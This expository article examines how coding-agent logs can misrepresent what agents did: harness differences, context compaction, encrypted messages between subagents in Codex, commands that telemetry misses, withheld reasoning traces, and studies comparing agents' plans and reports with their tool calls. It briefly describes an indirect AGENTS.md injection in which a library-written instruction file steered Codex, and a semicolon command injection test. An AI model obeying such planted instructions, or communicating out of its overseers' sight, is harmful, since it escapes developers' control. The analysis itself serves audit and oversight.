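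On the 45 hardest tasks, switching harness changed the outcome of 13 per cent of tasks at the median, the same as rerunning one harness. Switching model changed 26 per cent. On a larger set of about 445 tasks, with four models, Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent differed by an average of 0.2 percentage points, with a 90 per cent interval from −0.9 to 1.2. So an instruction stack about twenty times as long made hardly any difference to the average pass rate. On the hardest tasks, Liu and Han also took away Claude Code's editing tools, then its shell, and then used a release from a year earlier. None of these changes altered the number of tasks Claude Opus 5 solved by more than one.

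Individual models sometimes did much better or worse in a particular harness. With Qwen3.8-27B, OpenCode scored 8 to 9 points lower than the other two harnesses. The likely cause is that Claude Code prompted the model to continue when its reply hit the length limit and OpenCode did not, a difference that has little to do with instructions. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, OpenCode beat mini-SWE-agent by 14 points on the hardest tasks but by less than 2 on the larger set. Differences smaller than about 5 points could not be reliably detected for a single model, even on the larger set.

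Single runs can make a harness look more important than it is. Vats and Golev (2026), in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, cite a result in which Claude Opus 4.5 scored 52.1 per cent in one harness and 57.8 per cent in another on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line tasks. Liu and Han note that ten identical runs on SWE-bench Verified have differed by up to 6 points, so this 5.7-point gap could be mostly chance. Chance can't plausibly explain the difference in input tokens, which was 256.9 million against 3.9 million for the same two harnesses.

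*Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (Ben Sghaier, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern across 35 releases of one harness, Qwen Code. The researchers hosted the model themselves so that no provider could change it during the experiment. They ran each release twice on 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, for a total of 3,500 runs. The average success rate was 30.5 per cent, with no significant trend over time, but token use rose from about 391,000 per task in the first nine releases to nearly 668,000 in the latest ones.

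The success rate varied between releases, from 23 to 39 per cent. Ben Sghaier and colleagues attribute such swings to the harness because the two runs of each release gave the same outcome on 87.7 per cent of tasks. This seems too confident, because with disagreement on the other 12.3 per cent, 35 identical releases would typically show a gap of about 10 points between the best and the worst by chance. The observed gap of 16 points suggests that some releases really differed, but it would be risky to say which.

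Longer instructions also explain only part of the extra cost. The opening request grew by about 8 per cent, while the number of exchanges with the model grew by 18 per cent, and each exchange resends the conversation so far. Between versions 0.1.4 and 0.1.5, token use rose by 52 per cent while the success rate stayed at 26 per cent. Version 0.1.5 had rewritten the search tools and changed how the harness presents tool output to the model, but a developer who noticed the higher bill might well have blamed the model.

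Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) came closer to isolating the instruction stack in *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* by building a harness whose parts they could remove one at a time. In one version they removed planning, which consisted of instructions to keep a plan, a reminder at the start, a tool for updating the plan, and a copy of the plan in each request. In another they removed the tools for reading, searching and editing files, so the model had to do this work through the shell. The table shows the percentage of SWE-bench Verified tasks that each model solved.

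| Model | Full harness | Without planning | Shell only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-3 30B | 25.2 | 13.6 | 10.2 |
| Nemotron-3 120B | 44.0 | 46.6 | 42.4 |
| Nemotron-3 550B | 65.8 | 67.8 | 69.4 |
| Mistral-Medium-3.5 | 68.6 | 69.0 | 45.4 |

The four differences of more than 3 points are statistically significant, and the rest are not. The smallest model ended 68.6 per cent of its runs before editing anything when it had no planning, compared with 27.8 per cent when it did. Without the file tools, it kept calling tools it had learned in training that this harness no longer had. The largest Nemotron model did slightly better with only the shell, at less than half the cost. Mistral did much worse with only the shell, so a high score with the full harness doesn't guarantee that a model will do well without the extra tools. The comparison also reflects more than differences in text, because the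 file tools automatically checked edits for errors and the shell did not.

The size of the model's context can matter even more. In *Same Model, Different Harness*, Lewis (2026) kept the instructions the same and changed how one harness managed the context as it filled up. The modified version shortened old tool results and intervened when the model repeated itself. With a context of 20,480 tokens, these changes raised the number of tasks solved from 43 to 72 out of 169. With 262,144 tokens, the two versions solved 102 and 101. Lewis ran each task only once per version, but a gain of 29 tasks is too large to attribute to chance.

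Lewis's result suggests one way a long instruction stack could do harm. In the smaller context, Claude Code's 16,600 tokens of system prompt and tool definitions would leave fewer than 4,000 for the task, the code and the tool results. Developers who run small models on their own machines could plausibly face a similar shortage. In the much larger contexts of current commercial models, the same text costs money but takes up little of the space.

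These experiments all evaluate code mainly by whether it passes tests, so they can miss many of the effects a reviewer would care about. A rule about comments should almost never change a test result. In the date repair, the two-letter change and the new library both make the failing test pass, so a benchmark would score them the same. The closest evidence about the code itself is Liu and Han's comparison of which files the agent edited. On a scale where 1 means identical sets of files, two runs in the same harness scored 0.80 and two runs in different harnesses scored 0.79. The harness therefore had little effect on which files the model edited, but the comparison doesn't cover what the model wrote in them.

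### Instruction files in the project

Developers can add to the instruction stack with a file in the project folder, usually named `AGENTS.md` or `CLAUDE.md`. It might explain how to run the tests or which conventions the code follows. People on the project write the file, though often not the person who typed the prompt. Findings on how much these files help are mixed. *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (Khatri, 2026) reports that Lulla and colleagues found they made agents faster and reduced their output, while Gloaguen and colleagues found no significant effect on whether agents completed their tasks.

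Khatri tested the instruction files on 17 tasks from three Python projects. Codex with GPT-5.5 attempted all 17 tasks, and Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6 attempted 15. Each agent tried each of its tasks three times under each of three conditions: with no instruction file, with the file's full text always in its input, and with a set of reference pages it could consult. Khatri marked each attempt as a pass or fail using hidden tests from the project's own solution.

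| Condition | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| No instruction file | 53.3% | 58.8% |
| Full text always present | 55.6% | 56.9% |
| Reference pages to look up | 55.6% | 52.9% |

None of these differences is statistically significant, but the experiment could have missed a large effect. In Khatri's simulations, a true difference of 30 percentage points was detected only 57 per cent of the time. Reliably detecting a 10-point difference would take about 120 to 200 tasks. Khatri also calculated that the real differences were probably below 10 points for Claude Code and 15 for Codex, but described this as a summary of the data, not a firm demonstration that the files have no effect. That caution is justified because most tasks either passed every time or failed every time, whatever the condition, so they had little chance of showing any effect.

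The choice of tasks could also explain some of the disagreement between earlier studies. Of the 15 tasks that both agents attempted, 6 had mixed results for only one agent. A set of tasks that is informative about Codex may therefore reveal very little about Claude Code.

Khatri found that in attempts that narrowly failed, the agents mostly lacked skill, not information about the project. In one, the task was to renew a login token before it expired, but the agent wrote code that retried after a failure. A file of project conventions would be unlikely to prevent that kind of mistake.

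One instruction seems to have changed how Claude Code worked. The file for opshin, a compiler, warned that the full test suite takes more than 20 minutes. Without the file, Claude Code ran the full suite an average of 3.67 times per attempt. That fell to 2.44 times when the text was always present and 1.67 times when Claude Code could look it up. The average attempt became about ten minutes shorter, while pass rates across the experiment hardly changed. Someone reading a single attempt's log could see the warning and the tests Claude Code ran, but not the extra test runs the warning may have prevented. The finding rests on at most five tasks, and Khatri noticed the pattern only after the experiment, so it still needs a proper test.

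## What happens during a session that the log leaves out?

Paixão and colleagues captured only the first request of each session, before the agent had done anything. Forty requests later, most of the input may be the model's earlier replies, the files it has read and the output of its commands. A full log keeps all of this, but the harness does not always send all of it back to the model. The commands the harness runs can also have effects that don't appear in any tool result.

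### What the harness removes from the context

A model retains nothing from one request to the next, so it loses anything the harness stops resending. Compacting a long conversation can therefore remove facts the model still needs.

An agent can compact a conversation by having a model summarise it and then continuing from the summary. If the harness saves the summary as text, a reader of the log can check what survived. In Codex, according to *The Secret Sauce of the Codex Agent Loop* (2026), an outside digest of Bolin's post, a service at OpenAI replaces the history with an encrypted block. The user can't read the block to check which facts it still contains.

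Harnesses may also cut part of a long tool result before the model sees it, or shorten the result some steps later, as Lewis's modified harness did. Sometimes the model requests only part of a file. *Mind the Gap* (Holmwood, 2026) shows a call in which Claude Code reads a README file with a limit of 1,500 lines. If the file were longer, the rest would not reach the model, but someone skimming the log might assume that the agent had read the whole file.

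Older reasoning can disappear too. According to the same digest, Codex keeps the model's reasoning during a chain of tool calls but drops it between the user's turns. If the developer in the date repair later asked why the agent had chosen the library, the model would have to answer from its visible messages and actions, without the reasoning that came before the edit. Codex drops this reasoning by design, whereas a bug in Claude Code in 2026 kept deleting reasoning that should have remained available to the model.

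All these removals happen in h, the function that represents how the harness builds a request. The log may hold the whole history Hₜ while the request xₜ contains only part of it.

### A rule that the model no longer had

In another invented example, a developer asks an agent to make the billing program import invoices from a new supplier. The model's context holds 100,000 tokens, and the harness compacts the conversation when the next request would exceed 90,000.

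At step 4, the agent reads a 3,000-token file of import rules, which includes the rule "Reject any date that has no year." After step 40, the next request would be 92,000 tokens long, so the harness replaces the first 40 steps with a summary. The agent edits the date code at step 46.

| Part of the request | Before compaction | After compaction | At the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction stack | 16,000 | 16,000 | 16,000 |
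| Developer's request | 500 | 500 | 500 |
| Steps 1 to 40, word for word | 75,500 | 0 | 0 |
| Summary of those steps | 0 | 2,500 | 2,500 |
| Steps after compaction | 0 | 0 | 8,000 |
| Total tokens | 92,000 | 19,000 | 27,000 |

The summary records that the supplier writes the day first, but it omits the rule about the year. The agent then writes a parser that accepts "April" as a date. By this point the log contains 84,000 tokens of conversation, but the model has only 8,500 of them word for word. The rule was no longer in the context when the agent wrote the parser, so a reviewer who found it at step 4 would wrongly conclude that the agent had ignored it.

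The two explanations have different remedies. If the model ignored a rule in its context, the developer could try a clearer rule or add an automatic check. If compaction removed the rule, moving it to the project's instruction file would help, as long as the harness resends that file afterwards. A reviewer who can read the summary can tell which explanation is possible. If the harness stored an encrypted block instead, the reviewer can't rule out either one from the log.

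### Memory files and instructions loaded on demand

Some harnesses let the agent save notes in memory files and load them into later sessions. The later log may contain a note's text without showing why the agent wrote it. Suppose the agent noted three weeks ago that the billing project uses `dateutil`. To fully explain the new library, the developer would then need the earlier log, which they may no longer have.

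Khan and Kumar K S (2026), in *Soei*, measured how far apart such connected sessions can be. They examined 45 real sessions from April to October 2026 and looked for cases in which one session used content that another had produced, in any kind of file and not just memory files. They found 24 linked pairs, with a median gap of 8.8 days before content was reused. A simpler method, which links sessions no more than ten minutes apart, found only 6 of the 24. The content comparison may also have missed some links.

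A single session can be too long for the tool that displays it. Khan and Kumar K S calculated that a viewer limited to 2 MiB of each transcript would leave out 48.1 per cent of the data.

Other instructions enter the context only when the agent needs them. A harness might load a subfolder's instruction file once the agent opens something in that folder. It might also load a skill, which is a set of instructions for a particular kind of task, when a task calls for it. An agent can therefore end up following different instructions in two sessions that begin with the same request. If the log records a skill's name but not its text, a reader has to rely on the current version of the file, which someone may have edited since the session.

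The instructions may come from outside the project. NVIDIA's *Mitigating Indirect AGENTS.md Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* describes a staged attack in which a software library wrote its own instruction file during a build, and Codex followed it. OpenAI replied that this adds little to the risk that a malicious library already poses. But a file created during a build may never become part of the project's git history, which makes the code harder to explain.

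### Work handed to subagents

An agent can hand part of its task to a subagent, which is a separate model session with its own context. The subagent can read fifty files and send back one paragraph, and the main agent receives only that paragraph. OpenAI's documentation presents this as an advantage because it keeps unrelated work out of the main agent's context. The main agent decides how much of its own history to pass on. Subagents can start further subagents, with no fixed limit on the total, but by default only three can be active at once. OpenAI's server compacts each agent's context separately.

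One session can therefore involve several contexts, each missing different information. Suppose the search at step 2 of the date repair had gone to a subagent, which reported, "The project handles dates with `dateutil`." The main agent would not have seen that only `reports.py` used the library. To find the source of the mistake, the reviewer would need the subagent's log. The reviewer would also need the subagent's instructions to know whether the main agent had asked how the project parses dates or only which date libraries it uses.

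In June 2026, OpenAI's guide to subagents in Codex described a command for switching between agents and inspecting their work. That same month, the instructions that agents passed to each other began to disappear from local records.

### The encrypted instructions in Codex

On June 5, 2026, OpenAI merged a change to Codex that encrypts messages between agents. *The Multi-Agent Auditability Gap* (Vaughan, 2026) describes how it works. When the main model calls the tool that starts a subagent, it includes a message describing the task. OpenAI's server encrypts this message before returning the call to Codex on the developer's computer. Codex sends the encrypted text back as part of the subagent's input, and the server decrypts it when the subagent's model processes that input. The local history keeps the encrypted text, and the field that used to hold the readable version is empty. Codex treats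 later messages and follow-up tasks the same way.

At first, the change affected people who had enabled a new version of Codex's multi-agent system. A July 14 release made that version compulsory for GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra, while the smaller GPT-5.6 Luna stayed on the older, readable version. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's Codex now encrypts instructions between AI agents*, GPT-5.5 users also could not turn encryption off until OpenAI apparently moved that model back to the readable version. Some developers reported that the encrypted handoff failed because the message could not be decrypted, even when both agents used the same model.

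A developer could still see when the main agent had started a subagent, how long the subagent had existed and what it had produced, but not what task it had been given. Vaughan gives the example of a main agent that divides a change to login code among three subagents, one of which breaks the tests. The main agent might have told that subagent to update the tests or to rewrite them all. The log fits both possibilities, so the developer can't tell which agent made the mistake.

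On June 13, the developer ignatremizov complained in *Regression*, a bug report on Codex's GitHub page, that the change had removed the readable record of tasks. Vaughan identifies him as Ignat Remizov, chief technology officer of the payment service Zolvat. Remizov proposed that Codex keep sending the encrypted message but store a readable copy of up to 8 KiB beside it, and he published a modified version of Codex that does this.

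This would help a great deal with debugging, but the copy might differ from the encrypted message. Codex cannot decrypt the message, so the model presumably has to write the task twice, once in a field that the server encrypts and once in a field that it doesn't. Vaughan suggests instructing the main agent to write each task to a file before delegating it. That copy could also differ from the message, and he warns that the model may not always comply.

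OpenAI had not explained the encryption when The Decoder reported on it in July, so the proposed reasons are conjecture. Some developers suspect that OpenAI wants to stop competitors from training their models on these messages. The Decoder considers privacy just as plausible, because OpenAI's API already encrypts some intermediate data to avoid storing it in readable form on its servers. Vaughan suggests that encryption protects against attacks that trick a subagent into revealing its instructions.

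Neither privacy nor protection against such attacks seems to fully explain the encryption. Before June, readable messages already passed through the developer's computer, so OpenAI did not need encryption to avoid storing them on its own servers. The subagent also still receives the decrypted text, which an attacker could try to make it repeat. Wanting to keep the messages from competitors would better explain why the design hides them from users, but that is weak evidence of what OpenAI intended.

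The complaint was still open on July 27, with no official reply. By November, OpenAI's API documentation described encrypted messages as the standard way for agents to communicate, for all GPT-5.6 models and newer ones such as GPT-6.2 Astra. Its example is a message from a subagent back to the main agent, so the encryption there covers more than instructions. The task's name, the sender, the recipient and the setting for how much history to share remain readable. A descriptive task name could reveal much of the instruction, but the name in OpenAI's example is `agent_a`.

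Tool calls that the developer's own program must run also stay readable, and the sample code prints the text each subagent writes, but reasoning summaries are unavailable in this mode. The server adds fixed instructions to every agent. Developers can't remove these instructions, but OpenAI publishes the wording. The documentation covers a beta feature of the API, so it doesn't show whether Codex's local files now include a readable copy of the tasks.

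### What a command does besides returning a result

A tool result contains only what the command returned, which may leave out much of what the command did. After running the date test, the agent might receive only the words "1 passed". The test program could also have started other programs (child processes), left temporary files behind, or changed a database that a later test uses.

Some commands return while their work continues. Suppose the agent starts the billing program's web server at step 3 and corrects the code at step 5. If the server keeps running the old version, a test at step 6 will still fail. The log shows a correction followed by a failure, so a reader could easily blame the correction. To find the real cause, the reader would need to know that the server was still running the old code.

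Web pages can change after the agent reads them. If the log keeps only the address or a shortened copy, a reviewer who opens the page later may find different advice from what the agent followed. The reviewer can avoid this problem if the log keeps the full text that the model received.

A log can also show changes that never happened. In the sessions that Khan and Kumar K S examined, only 40 of 3,548 file changes (1.1 per cent) were requested but never succeeded. Monitoring software that recorded each change when the agent requested it would list all 40 as completed. The software could easily avoid this error by waiting for the result of each call.

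### Comparing telemetry with the operating system's records

The operating system records which programs start, so its records can be used to check the harness's own. Holmwood, who works for a security vendor, compared the two for Claude Code on Windows. He also captured the network traffic, which contained the tool calls as the model wrote them.

Windows does not record which tool call caused a program to start. Holmwood therefore put a unique marker in each test command so that he could match the records, and then tried to create cases where the records disagreed.

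| Test | Network capture and telemetry | Windows process records |
|---|---|---|
| An ordinary command | The model's command | The same command inside a longer script |
| A command that includes a variable | The variable, `$env:COMPUTERNAME` | The computer's actual name |
| A sentence with a semicolon, not in quotation marks | One command | That command and the calculator program |
| An outside tool designed to do nothing | A successful call | No matching program |

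In the first test, the telemetry already differed slightly from what ran. Claude Code had put the model's command inside its own script, which also wrote the current folder's location to a temporary file. The telemetry event was called a tool result, but it included the command the model had requested and not the rest of the script.

In the third test, the semicolon ended one command and began another, so the next word, "calc", opened the calculator. Holmwood checked every program start during that run and found 27 with no record of their own in the telemetry or the network capture. One was the calculator. Claude Code had started the other 26 on its own initiative, including git commands, searches of the Windows registry and a check for other editors and agents.

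The calculator is the less troubling discovery because the logged command contained the semicolon and the word "calc", so a reader who knew how PowerShell handles them could have predicted the result. Nothing in the other two records mentioned or implied the 26 programs that the harness started. Many of these probably didn't affect the code, but some could have. For example, if Claude Code put a git command's output into a later request, that output became part of the model's input.

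Operating-system records are hard to use in ordinary work. A session with a single tool call produced around 900 process events, and normal commands don't contain Holmwood's markers. The records also omit the user's prompt, so they cannot show what the agent was trying to do. Holmwood recorded only process events, which would miss a file change made by a program that was already running. He could confirm that one tool had done nothing because the expected file was not on the disk.

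He designed these tests to produce disagreements and cautions that many of them do not work every time. The tests are good evidence that such gaps exist in Claude Code on Windows, but they don't measure how often a gap affects real work.

### Code that works on only one computer

The passing test in the date repair also depended on the `dateutil` library already being installed on the developer's computer, which the log may not show. If `dateutil` had been installed with another package and `requirements.txt` did not list it, the repair would work on that computer but could fail on a colleague's. A package that the code needs but the project does not list is called an undeclared dependency.

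In *AI-Generated Code Is Not Reproducible (Yet)*, Vangala, Adibifar and colleagues (2025) tested whether projects written by agents would run elsewhere. They gave the same 100 prompts to Claude Code, Codex and Google's Gemini agent, producing 300 projects. Every prompt asked for a complete list of packages and for code that would run in a clean environment. The researchers installed only what the agent had listed, on a cloud computer that they reset after each project. They counted a project as a success only if it ran without repairs.

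| Language | Projects | Ran without repairs |
|---|---|---|
| Python | 120 | 89.2% |
| JavaScript | 105 | 61.9% |
| Java | 75 | 44.0% |
| All | 300 | 68.3% |

Only 10 of the 95 unsuccessful projects failed because of a missing package, although the paper emphasizes dependencies. Undeclared packages stopped about one in thirty of all the projects. Faulty code accounted for 50 of the 95, and another 16 were too malformed to process. The 95 also include 14 projects that ran but needed an outside service, such as a database, to work fully.

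The paper's figures for undeclared packages are less reliable. In one place it reports that 13 per cent of projects have an incomplete list, but its detailed table contains 13 such projects, which is 4.3 per cent. It also reports that running a project loads 13.5 times as many packages as the agent declared, which is the average of 12.3 for Python, 9.7 for JavaScript and 18.4 for Java. Elsewhere it gives 2.5, 1.0 and 9.5 for the same languages.

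Code normally loads some packages beyond those the agent declared, because most packages depend on others and the installer fetches those automatically. In one machine-learning project, the agent declared three packages, the code imported a fourth, and running it loaded 52. Most of the extra packages would cause a colleague no trouble on the day of the repair, but they could matter months later if the installer fetched newer versions that behaved differently.

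The agents in the study date from 2025, and newer ones may well write fewer broken projects. But the one-in-thirty figure could be too low for everyday work, because developers rarely ask for a complete list of packages and agents often work on computers that already have many installed. A missing entry in `requirements.txt` would then cause no error during the session, and the log would contain only a passing test.

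## Can the model's reasoning be read in the log?

At step 3 of the date repair, the model reasoned and then edited `dates.py`. A reviewer who wants to know why it chose the library would start with that reasoning, but the log has only a one-line summary and an encrypted string. Most developers who use a commercial model would find the same or less, because Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all withhold the reasoning trace, the text a model generates while working towards an answer.

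### What each provider returns

According to Anthropic's *Thinking*, a developer guide from November 2026, Claude's reasoning arrives in "thinking blocks", separate from the answer. Each block has a field for readable text and a signature, which is an encrypted copy of the full reasoning. The readable text is always a summary. On newer models, including Claude Opus 5.5, the field is empty unless the developer asks for the summary. Anthropic also redacts some reasoning for safety and returns it with no readable text.

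OpenAI likewise provides a summary of the reasoning only on request, and for its latest models it may first require developers to verify their organisation. It keeps the reasoning itself on its servers or, if the developer has turned storage off, returns it encrypted. Google's *Gemini thinking*, a guide to the Gemini 2.5 and 3 series, describes an encrypted signature that is always present and a summary that is off by default.

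Open-weight models are different because anyone can download and run them. Anyone who runs gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight models, can read the full reasoning trace, as the company's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* explains.

| Provider | Readable text | Encrypted reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A summary, off by default on newer models | In every thinking block |
| OpenAI | A summary, on request | Returned when OpenAI does not store the response |
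| Google (Gemini 2.5 and 3) | A summary, on request and sometimes empty | In every thought step |
| Open-weight models such as gpt-oss | The full trace | None |

The reasoning field can be empty even when the model did reason, because summaries may be turned off or the API may have stopped sending them. JD42 reported in *'concise' reasoning summary returns null since March 27* that one of OpenAI's summary settings had begun returning nothing. A Gemini user reported in *Missing Gemini thought summaries* that summaries had stopped for ordinary requests but still arrived when the program received the response piece by piece. These are isolated reports, but they show how two harnesses could log different amounts of reasoning from the same model.

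Text in the field may not be reasoning either. Several recent Claude models can write short progress updates between tool calls for the person watching. If the developer has turned summaries on, these updates arrive in the same kind of block as the reasoning summaries, and a reader can't tell the two apart.

### Text the model can read and its user cannot

Like the rest of the context, the model's reasoning is lost after a tool call unless the next request supplies it again. In the date repair, the exchange around the edit works like this:

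1. The model generates its reasoning and a call to edit `dates.py`.
2. The provider's server encrypts the reasoning and returns it with the call.
3. The harness makes the edit, then sends the encrypted string back with the result.
4. The server decrypts the string and puts the original reasoning into the model's input.
5. The model continues from there and asks to run the test.

Sending back the encrypted string lets a provider restore the reasoning without keeping a copy, which OpenAI needs for customers whose data it has agreed not to retain. If OpenAI does store the response, the harness can send the response's ID instead, and the local file may not contain even the encrypted string.

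The harness has to return the string exactly as it received it. Anthropic requires this whenever the model is in the middle of using tools. According to Google Cloud, newer Gemini models reject a request that lacks the signatures, even at the lowest reasoning setting.

Anthropic uses a different model to write the summary, and the model doing the work never receives it. The summary a developer reads in the log therefore had no influence on the edit.

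A log can also contain encrypted reasoning that the next model never saw. Claude Opus 5.5 cannot read reasoning from Claude Fable 5.1, so if a developer switches from Fable to Opus during a session, Anthropic's server drops the earlier reasoning. OpenAI drops reasoning when a session moves to a different model family or to a less capable model. Both companies can list the dropped items in the response. If the harness saved that list, a reader could use it to work out what the model received.

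When Bolin described Codex, it dropped the model's reasoning between the user's turns, but OpenAI's API now keeps that reasoning by default for the GPT-5.6 models. If the developer asked one of these models why it had chosen the library, the model might still have its original reasoning in context, but the developer could not check the answer against that reasoning.

### What the session file contains

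If the developer had used Claude Code with a recent model, the reasoning before the edit might appear in the session file like this (in simplified form):

```
{"type": "thinking",
 "thinking": "",
 "signature": "EuYBCkQIDhgCKkB7xW..."}
```

With summaries turned on, the same block might read:

```
{"type": "thinking",
 "thinking": "The format puts the month first. I'll use dateutil with the day first.",
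 "signature": "EuYBCkQIDhgCKkB7xW..."}
```

McCanna (2026), in *The text in Claude Code's "Extended Thinking" output is not authentic*, describes finding the first version in his own files, a 600-character signature with no text. He points out that the reasoning Claude Code can display on the screen is also a summary. Anthropic's default probably explains why the Apache SkyWalking documentation describes the reasoning text in these files as usually empty.

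Other logs can look more complete than they are. The Copilot logs that Richards and colleagues collected contain reasoning text, but where the model came from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google, that text is presumably also a summary. Researchers who use such logs to study how agents reason would be studying the model that wrote the summaries as well as the agent's own model.

### What a summary can lose

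Anthropic describes its summaries as preserving the key ideas of the reasoning. This is often enough to follow what an agent is doing, but a reviewer's question may depend on a detail that the summarising model left out. Here are two invented traces that could both lead to the summary above:

| | Full reasoning before the edit |
|---|---|
| Trace A | "Swapping the day and month would fix this. But the instruction file prefers established libraries, so I'll use `dateutil`." |
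| Trace B | "Swapping the day and month would fix this. But customers may type dates in other ways, and `dateutil` accepts almost anything." |

If the model had written trace A, the developer could add an exception to the instruction file. That exception wouldn't address the concern in trace B, for which the developer would need to tell the agent that the billing program must reject unusual dates. The summary omits the model's reason and the simpler repair it considered first.

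Rejected alternatives are an important part of reasoning. Anthropic describes Claude as trying approaches, checking intermediate results and abandoning what does not work. OpenAI says a model's reasoning can run from a few hundred to tens of thousands of tokens. A summary of a few sentences must leave out nearly all of a long trace, and it seems especially likely to omit the abandoned approaches.

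Even so, a summary can contain things that the answer doesn't. In an example from OpenAI's documentation, a user asks for the capital of France. The answer is one sentence, but the summary mentions the idea of adding something about the city's history, art and culture. If the summary in the date repair had mentioned the two-letter change, the reviewer would at least know that the model had considered it.

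All three providers also report how many tokens the model spent on reasoning. In Anthropic's *Extended thinking*, this number has its own field in the record of token use. One of Google's examples has 297 reasoning tokens and 171 answer tokens. The count doesn't show whether the model used those 297 tokens to compare two solutions or to repeat the question.

A count of zero is more informative, because it means the model wrote no reasoning before it acted, so there is no hidden text to look for. If a log lacks the count, a reviewer can roughly estimate it from the length of the encrypted string.

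### Why providers withhold the trace

When OpenAI introduced its o1 reasoning models in 2024, it gave competitive advantage as one reason for hiding the trace. In *Notes on OpenAI’s new o1 chain-of-thought models*, Willison took this to mean that the company did not want other models to learn from reasoning it had invested in. Training one model on another's output is called distillation.

OpenAI and Anthropic now emphasize safety more. A distilled model can acquire some of the original's abilities without its safeguards. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* gives the example of a copy that helps with cyberattacks the original would have refused to assist. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* makes the same argument and describes distillation campaigns that use thousands of fake accounts. In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* that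 it had stopped an attempt to extract its models' reasoning, with activity going back to early July. The threat seems real, though the evidence comes from the companies themselves.

OpenAI also tested how much the trace adds by comparing student models trained on what users can normally see (answers, reasoning summaries and tool interactions) with students that had the exact traces. The students with the exact traces did better on cyber tasks (O'Shei, 2026, *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*).

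This result supports both OpenAI's decision and the users' complaint. If the student models learned more from the traces, the traces contain useful information that the summaries and visible actions lack. It is unclear how much of that information would help a reviewer, because a detail that improves a student model may not explain a particular edit.

In its advice on gpt-oss, OpenAI gives developers another reason not to show raw traces to users. A trace might contain harmful content or reveal instructions that the developer meant to keep private. Revealing instructions matters less with coding agents, since the user may have written the project's instructions and can often capture the harness's.

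The last reason is privacy. Anthropic notes that reasoning can contain private information, which encryption hides from anyone who inspects a shared log. On some recent models, including Claude Sonnet 5.5, Anthropic's server uses a block only for the account that created it or a linked account. But encryption also stops developers from checking what a log contains before they publish it. In 2026, researchers showed that encrypted blocks in public logs could be read and sometimes contained secrets such as passwords, according to *Stealing AI Reasoning Traces* (Schneier, 2026). Providers had introduced countermeasures by August, according to *AIの“秘密の思考”が抜き取られるおそれ 過去にログを公開した開発者は要注意* (Raymond, 2026).

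### Why users want to read it

McCanna's objection is about audits. A company may promise its customers a record of why its agent acted as it did, but it can't produce one from local files if the reasoning in them is encrypted. His argument assumes that the trace accurately explains the decision. Whether it does is a separate question.

Willison was more concerned with building software. When a complex prompt gives a bad result, the developer needs to find out how the model interpreted it, and Willison called hiding those details "a big step backwards". In the date repair, traces A and B differ in how the model interpreted the prompt, and they call for different corrections.

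O'Shei argues that users pay for the reasoning tokens and need them to supervise agents that work on their own. He accepts that the traces are not completely reliable, but says they are often the first sign that an agent is going wrong. Someone who can read them may be able to stop the agent before it does something destructive.

This seems the most persuasive of the three arguments, because a trace can be a useful warning without being a complete explanation. A provider can monitor the reasoning for general dangers such as cyberattacks, but it would not know that this billing program must reject incomplete dates. The developer knows this but can't read the reasoning, although turning on summaries would help if the summaries included the date rule.

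OpenAI makes the gpt-oss reasoning traces available for analysis and safety research, but results from those models may not apply to the commercial models that most coding agents use.

Distillation is mainly a concern when someone collects traces in very large numbers. A reviewer may need only one, which would reveal very little. But it is hard for a provider to distinguish that reviewer from someone who requests one trace from each of a thousand accounts. One solution would be to grant access by individual agreement.

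### Who can get a full trace

Anthropic has offered such agreements. Claude Sonnet 3.7 returned its full thinking to everyone. The Claude 4 models returned summaries instead, and the 2025 edition of Anthropic's *Extended thinking* told customers who needed the full output "in rare cases" to contact the sales team. Customers who used Claude through Amazon's cloud had to ask their account team, according to AWS's *Extended thinking*. In June 2026, McCanna said that access required an enterprise agreement.

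Anthropic's November guide no longer mentions this route and says that no display setting returns the raw reasoning. Some customers may still have access under private contracts. OpenAI and Google offer developers only summaries.

Asking the agent to repeat its reasoning is unlikely to help. Anthropic warns that, on several recent Claude models, the API may refuse a request to include the internal reasoning in the reply. The model can still explain its choice in a new message, but that explanation is not the original reasoning trace.

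A developer who needs full traces can run an open-weight model in a harness that saves them. For the date repair, this would mean starting again with a different model. The reviewer could then read the reasoning behind the new repair, but not the original one.

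## Does the agent's own account match what it did?

The developer in the date repair can't read the model's full reasoning, but the session ends with a message such as "I fixed the date parsing in `dates.py`, and the test now passes." Developers often rely on this final report instead of reading the whole log. The agent may also have announced a plan before it started, and it wrote a reasoning trace as it worked. All three are the model's own descriptions of its work, and some are much easier to check than others.

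| Account | Evidence to check it against | What usually stays open |
|---|---|---|
| Plan | The tool calls that followed | Why the agent dropped a step |
| Final report | Tool calls and their results, the changed files, the state of the branch or server | Whether the report's explanation of a fault is right |
| Reasoning trace | The files and results it mentions | Whether the reasons in it led to the action |

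Plans are often specific enough for such a check. *An Exploratory Study of Agent Plans for Agentic AI Coding Tools* (2026) examined 85 plan files from ten open-source projects. Of these, 54 had a section on implementation steps, 46 had one on files and locations, and 40 had one on testing. A reader can compare all of this with the tool calls. (One project supplied 66 of the 85 files, so the proportions may not be typical.)

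### Matching plans and reports to the log

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, compared agents' accounts with their tool calls in an earlier release of SWE-chat, with 5,851 sessions and 355,942 tool calls. They used the tool calls as the reference because the harness, not the model, records them.

The study compared the three accounts by reducing each to a sequence of action types: reading, writing, running commands, using the network, managing tasks or subagents, and everything else. Fixed rules could sort the tool calls, but finding the plans took more interpretation. A message before the last tool call counted as a possible plan if it contained a numbered list or a phrase like "let me". Any reasoning text also counted as a possible plan, although few sessions had any. The session's last message counted as the report.

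Claude Haiku 4.5, a language model, extracted 28,260 planned steps and 20,641 claims from this text. Another 16,946 planned steps came from the task lists that some agents keep with a special tool. If a claim named a file or command, a rule matched it to the first log entry containing that name. Rules settled 45.2 per cent of the claims, and a language model judged nearly all the rest.

Two of the measures compare whole sequences. LCS is the length of the longest series of action types that two sequences share in the same order, ignoring anything in between:

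divergence = 1 − LCS(plan, log) / length of plan

repair = [LCS(report, plan) − LCS(report, log)] / length of report

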